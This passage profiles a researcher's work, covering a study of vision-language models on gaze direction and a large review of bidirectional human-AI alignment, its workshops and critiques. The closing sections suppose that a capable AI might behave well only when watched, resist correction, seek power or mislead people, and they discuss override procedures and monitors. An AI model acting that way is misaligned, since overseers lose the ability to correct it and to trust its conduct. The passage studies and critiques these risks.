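People often show which object they mean by looking at it. *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025) tested whether models can use this cue. Zory Zhang and Pinyuan Feng led the study, and Ma was one of four equal advisers. The team took 900 photos of a person looking at one of two to four objects on a table and asked 111 models which object the person was looking at. On this task, 94 of the models did no better than chance (about 42% overall), while 65 human participants averaged 91%.

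The newer and larger models tested were hardly more accurate than the older and smaller ones, and the researchers took this as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations". They also suspected that the better models were using the direction of the head and not the eyes.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in a revised version of the study, *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They took 1,360 new photos, in some of which the head pointed at one object and the eyes at another. The revision also covers newer models, whereas Ma's other four studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier. When the pose was natural, GPT-5.2 picked the right object 64% of the time with two objects on the table and 31% with four. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. People had scored 94% and 76% on the earlier photos, which were about equally difficult. When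 head and eyes disagreed, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the object in front of the face more often than the one the person was looking at.

The researchers then tried to rule out simpler explanations. Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2, and listing the objects from left to right raised its accuracy by only about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues now think the main cause is training data, because internet images seldom show eyes clearly and usually show the head and eyes pointing the same way. To test this, they gave GazeLLE, a specialized gaze model, extra training on their own photos. Its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 34.2% when the head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 65.2% to 76.8% in natural poses.

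This shows that suitable examples can reduce the bias, but it is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused it. The training and test photos came from the same collection, with the same few people and objects, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that collection. *VL4Gaze* (2025), a separate benchmark, also found that large models interpreted gaze poorly until they were trained for the task.

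## The move into human-AI alignment

Ma's first paper on human-AI alignment, a literature review with 24 authors, came out in June 2024. It reported no new model or experiment. Ma was still continuing his earlier work on word learning and spatial language, and dblp lists a preprint from the same month that he co-wrote on language-model agents that drive cars.

### The review of 411 papers

In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) set out to clarify what researchers mean by "alignment". Hua Shen, then at Michigan, led the project. The team began with 34,213 papers, mainly from 2019 to January 2024 and from leading conferences in language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The team then kept the 411 that could help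 answer at least one of six questions, such as which human values researchers had tried to build into AI.

Other researchers would find this selection hard to repeat. The team says a paper needed only one keyword to pass, and the keywords include "model", "algorithm" and "agent". Most machine-learning abstracts contain at least one of these, so the team must have applied a stricter rule than the one it describes.

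Thirteen of the authors read the papers and labelled their contents. Shen covered all 411, and the other twelve each took a share. After the team settled on its final categories, two authors labelled each paper again and agreed 78% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

According to an appendix, Ma helped select and label papers as part of the language-processing team, helped design the labels, and developed the category for human values. He also worked on the text about the taxonomy of values and the gaps in research on them.

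The taxonomy starts from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into four broad types: self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), self-transcendence (such as care for others), openness to change, and conservation (such as security and tradition). The team matched the values it found in the papers to these types, then added a fifth for what people want from AI as a tool, covering usability and resemblance to humans. The resulting table has 69 values, but the team found no papers on some of them, including loyalty, humility, obedience and protecting the environment.

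Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment research often overlooks such values, but the count supports only the narrower claim that few researchers study them by name. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to give loyalty some weight even if no paper mentions it.

### Two directions of alignment

The framework divides alignment into two directions. "Align AI to humans" covers the usual work of finding out what people want and building it into a system through training data, feedback or adjustments during use. "Align humans to AI" covers helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI. Slides for a 2025 NeurIPS tutorial call the second direction "Align Humans with AI", which sounds less like people should give way to machines.

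A household robot can illustrate both directions, though the example is not from the review. A woman asks her robot to clear the kitchen table, and it throws away a newspaper she hasn't finished. After she tells it so, the robot adapts to her by leaving newspapers alone and asking before it throws away other papers. She also learns that its camera sits at waist height, so it has not seen the top shelf when it reports that the shelf is empty. She adapts to the robot by checking the shelf herself instead of relying on those reports.

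After a few months she stops using the top shelf. She may prefer this, or she may be working around a badly placed camera, but a robot that learned from her behaviour would treat it as a preference.

Shen and colleagues argue that alignment research has neglected this kind of change over time. They cite a study in which an AI writing assistant changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, which changed what they needed from the next assistant. They also cite earlier work by Shen and Ting-Hao Huang, who found that explanations of AI output did not help users spot the AI's errors, even though developers considered the explanations effective. Developers could have discovered this only by watching people use them.

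### Gaps and recommendations

The team counted how many papers fell into each category. Most studies of how people specify their values relied on explicit feedback, such as ratings and rankings, and far fewer inferred values from behaviour, such as which suggestions a user discards. Automatic evaluation was much more common than human evaluation. HCI researchers collected richer signals, including sketches and location, but developers rarely used them in training.

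In the other direction, many studies explained particular AI decisions to users, while few taught the general skills people need to judge AI. Most studies also assumed that the AI was a less capable assistant. Shen and colleagues warned that AI might surpass people, and asked for research on how people can work with such systems.

Their recommendations address three challenges, ordered from near-term to long-term. The first is to specify values well. They suggest using democratic procedures to choose among competing values, and interfaces that draw out what people want through conversation, since many users struggle to write a good prompt. The second is to keep up with change by updating AI as people's values shift and giving people ways to check work they could not do themselves. The third is to ensure that people can still understand, stop and correct AI as it becomes more autonomous. These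 are research proposals that the team did not test.

### The workshop and the NeurIPS version

Ma had a more prominent role in the workshop that followed, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, which took place in Singapore on 28 April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The programme page lists him second of 15 organisers, after Shen, and also includes Chai. The organisers wanted to apply techniques such as reinforcement learning and interactive learning to systems that keep adapting as people and circumstances change. They also asked how to evaluate alignment while it is changing and how to maintain it across different populations.

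In posts on Bluesky, Ma (2025) called for papers, recruited reviewers, and announced a sister session at CHI, the main HCI conference. Authors could present at either event. He did not go to Singapore, because the NAACL conference, where he was teaching the tutorial on grounding, came right afterwards.

Ma is not an author of either paper about the CHI events. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 session, and *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a follow-up workshop at CHI 2026. Each paper has 11 authors, and only four people signed both. In the 2026 proposal, the organisers report that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions and that over 100 people filled the room at the 2025 CHI session.

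It is less clear whether Ma is an author of the review's later version, which appeared in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The proceedings page for *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 of the original 24 authors, leaving out Ma, Sushrita Rakshit and Rada Mihalcea. Microsoft's page for the same paper lists all 24, but its underlying record gives June 2024 as the publication date and links to the preprint, so the list may be the preprint's. The proceedings page is therefore the better evidence for the 2025 version. Neither page explains the difference.

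### Ma's own account of the difference

In his research statement, Ma puts grounding and alignment under one heading, which he describes as connecting language to everything non-linguistic, but he also distinguishes between them ("grounding != alignment"). He mentions that "we wrote something on alignment", presumably the review. He promised to explain how the two differ, but this was still on his to-do list in December 2025.

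In the statement, he places alignment "in post-training and at inference time". Post-training is the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, and inference time is when people are using it. He describes the goal as human-like planning and reasoning that is "deliberate, (inter)active, lifelong, and steerable". "Steerable" is close to the review's idea of aligning AI to humans, but he mentions neither human values nor people adapting to AI.

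Bidirectional alignment, as the review describes it, sounds more like another entry in Ma's statement that he labels as grounding. That entry is about people and AI who share an environment but have different mental states, and who work towards common ground, meaning the knowledge that both sides know they share. The woman and her robot fit it well, because she has to learn what the robot can see and it has to learn what she means. Much of the overlap between Ma's two subjects therefore falls under grounding by his labels.

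An example can illustrate the difference between grounding and alignment, though Ma has not endorsed this way of drawing it. A robot might correctly identify the bottle of pills a child is asking for and hand it over, which its owner would never want. Better grounding would not prevent this, because the robot already understood the request. It would help a robot that tries to help but brings the wrong bottle.

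### How far grounding led to alignment

The review's treatment of theory of mind is the best textual evidence for a link. Shen and colleagues count theory of mind as a form of implicit feedback, since a system could learn what people value by working out their mental states. Their definition lists seven categories, from beliefs to non-literal communication. Ma and his co-authors used the same seven in 2023 to compare theory-of-mind tests, so Ma probably brought the list to the review.

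A second link dates from December 2024, when Ma reposted a colleague's plans for that year's NeurIPS conference. The plans included presenting the study of spatial viewpoints at a workshop on pluralistic alignment, which means making AI serve people whose values and perspectives differ. The study's finding about grounding, that GPT-4o tends to follow English spatial conventions in other languages, is directly relevant to that goal.

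The review's selection rules suggest a weaker connection between the two subjects. Shen and colleagues left out pure computer vision, speech, physical robots and autonomous vehicles. They also excluded "multi-modal alignment", an unrelated use of the word that means matching text with images or other data. These rules would have made most of Ma's own grounding papers ineligible, including *World-to-Words* and his work on the household robot and on talking to self-driving cars. The team suggests that its taxonomy of values could apply to vision and robotics, but it did not survey those fields.

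Ma already knew some of the people involved. Chai and Qiaozhu Mei, both advisers on the review, had earlier written a paper with him and Jiaqi Ma, which dblp lists as a 2022 preprint and a 2023 journal article. The paper was about choosing which data to label when training graph neural networks, which process data about connected things, so it is not evidence of an early interest in alignment. Twelve of the review's 24 authors, including Shen, gave Michigan as their affiliation. Ma has not said why he joined. His research may have led him to the topic, or colleagues nearby may have been starting a large project and needed people who knew the language-processing literature, or both.

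### Whether the second direction is alignment

Shen and colleagues interpret the second direction broadly, including courses on using AI, tools for writing better prompts, AI tutors for public speaking, and research on job losses. Teachers, interface designers and social scientists already work on these things without calling them alignment. If all of this counts as alignment, the word no longer refers specifically to the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, and a company could claim progress on alignment by publishing a better user guide.

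In the title of a 2024 paper, Eric Gilbert similarly wrote that alignment of "the sensible kind" is "Just Human-Centered Computing". Shen and colleagues cite the paper and thank Gilbert for his feedback. Gilbert treats the overlap as good sense, but someone worried about losing control of AI could agree that the two are the same and conclude that the bidirectional view leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

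That worry has some basis, because the framework works best when the AI cooperates. The woman's robot changed when she corrected it. A more capable system with a reason to avoid correction might behave well whenever she was watching. She would then adapt by trusting it more, as people reasonably do with a system that has a good record, which would increase the danger.

Shen and colleagues defend their broad use of "alignment" by arguing that people need to understand an AI system in order to tell it what they want. The second direction also includes teaching people to doubt the system, audit it and decide when not to use it. This is a good defence of part of the framework. People who supervise AI need to know when to switch it off, so training them does belong to alignment. It is less clear why an AI tutor for public speaking belongs there.

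They also discuss resistance to correction directly, in their third challenge. They warn that advanced systems may seek power, or mislead and disobey people. They call for "corrigible" designs, which let people easily intervene and correct a system, with override procedures that can halt or redirect it. They want researchers to check an AI's honesty by comparing what it does with activity inside its network, much as a polygraph compares a person's answers with bodily signs. They also propose giving the people in charge live dashboards, automatic monitors that flag unusual behaviour, and practice in simulated emergencies.

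The authors acknowledge the problem but say little about how to solve it. An override procedure works only if the system does not find a way around it, which is difficult to ensure. Their survey could not help much either, because they chose to study what AI models produce and left out research on what happens inside them. The polygraph idea depends on that research. None of the four themes in the 2026 workshop proposal (values, interfaces, evaluation and long-term co-evolution) is about a system that resists correction.

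None of this shows what Ma thinks about losing control of AI. These passages appear in the review's future-work section, and the appendix credits several other authors with ideas for that section but credits Ma with the work on values. His research statement does not mention extinction risk, regulation or a pause in AI development.
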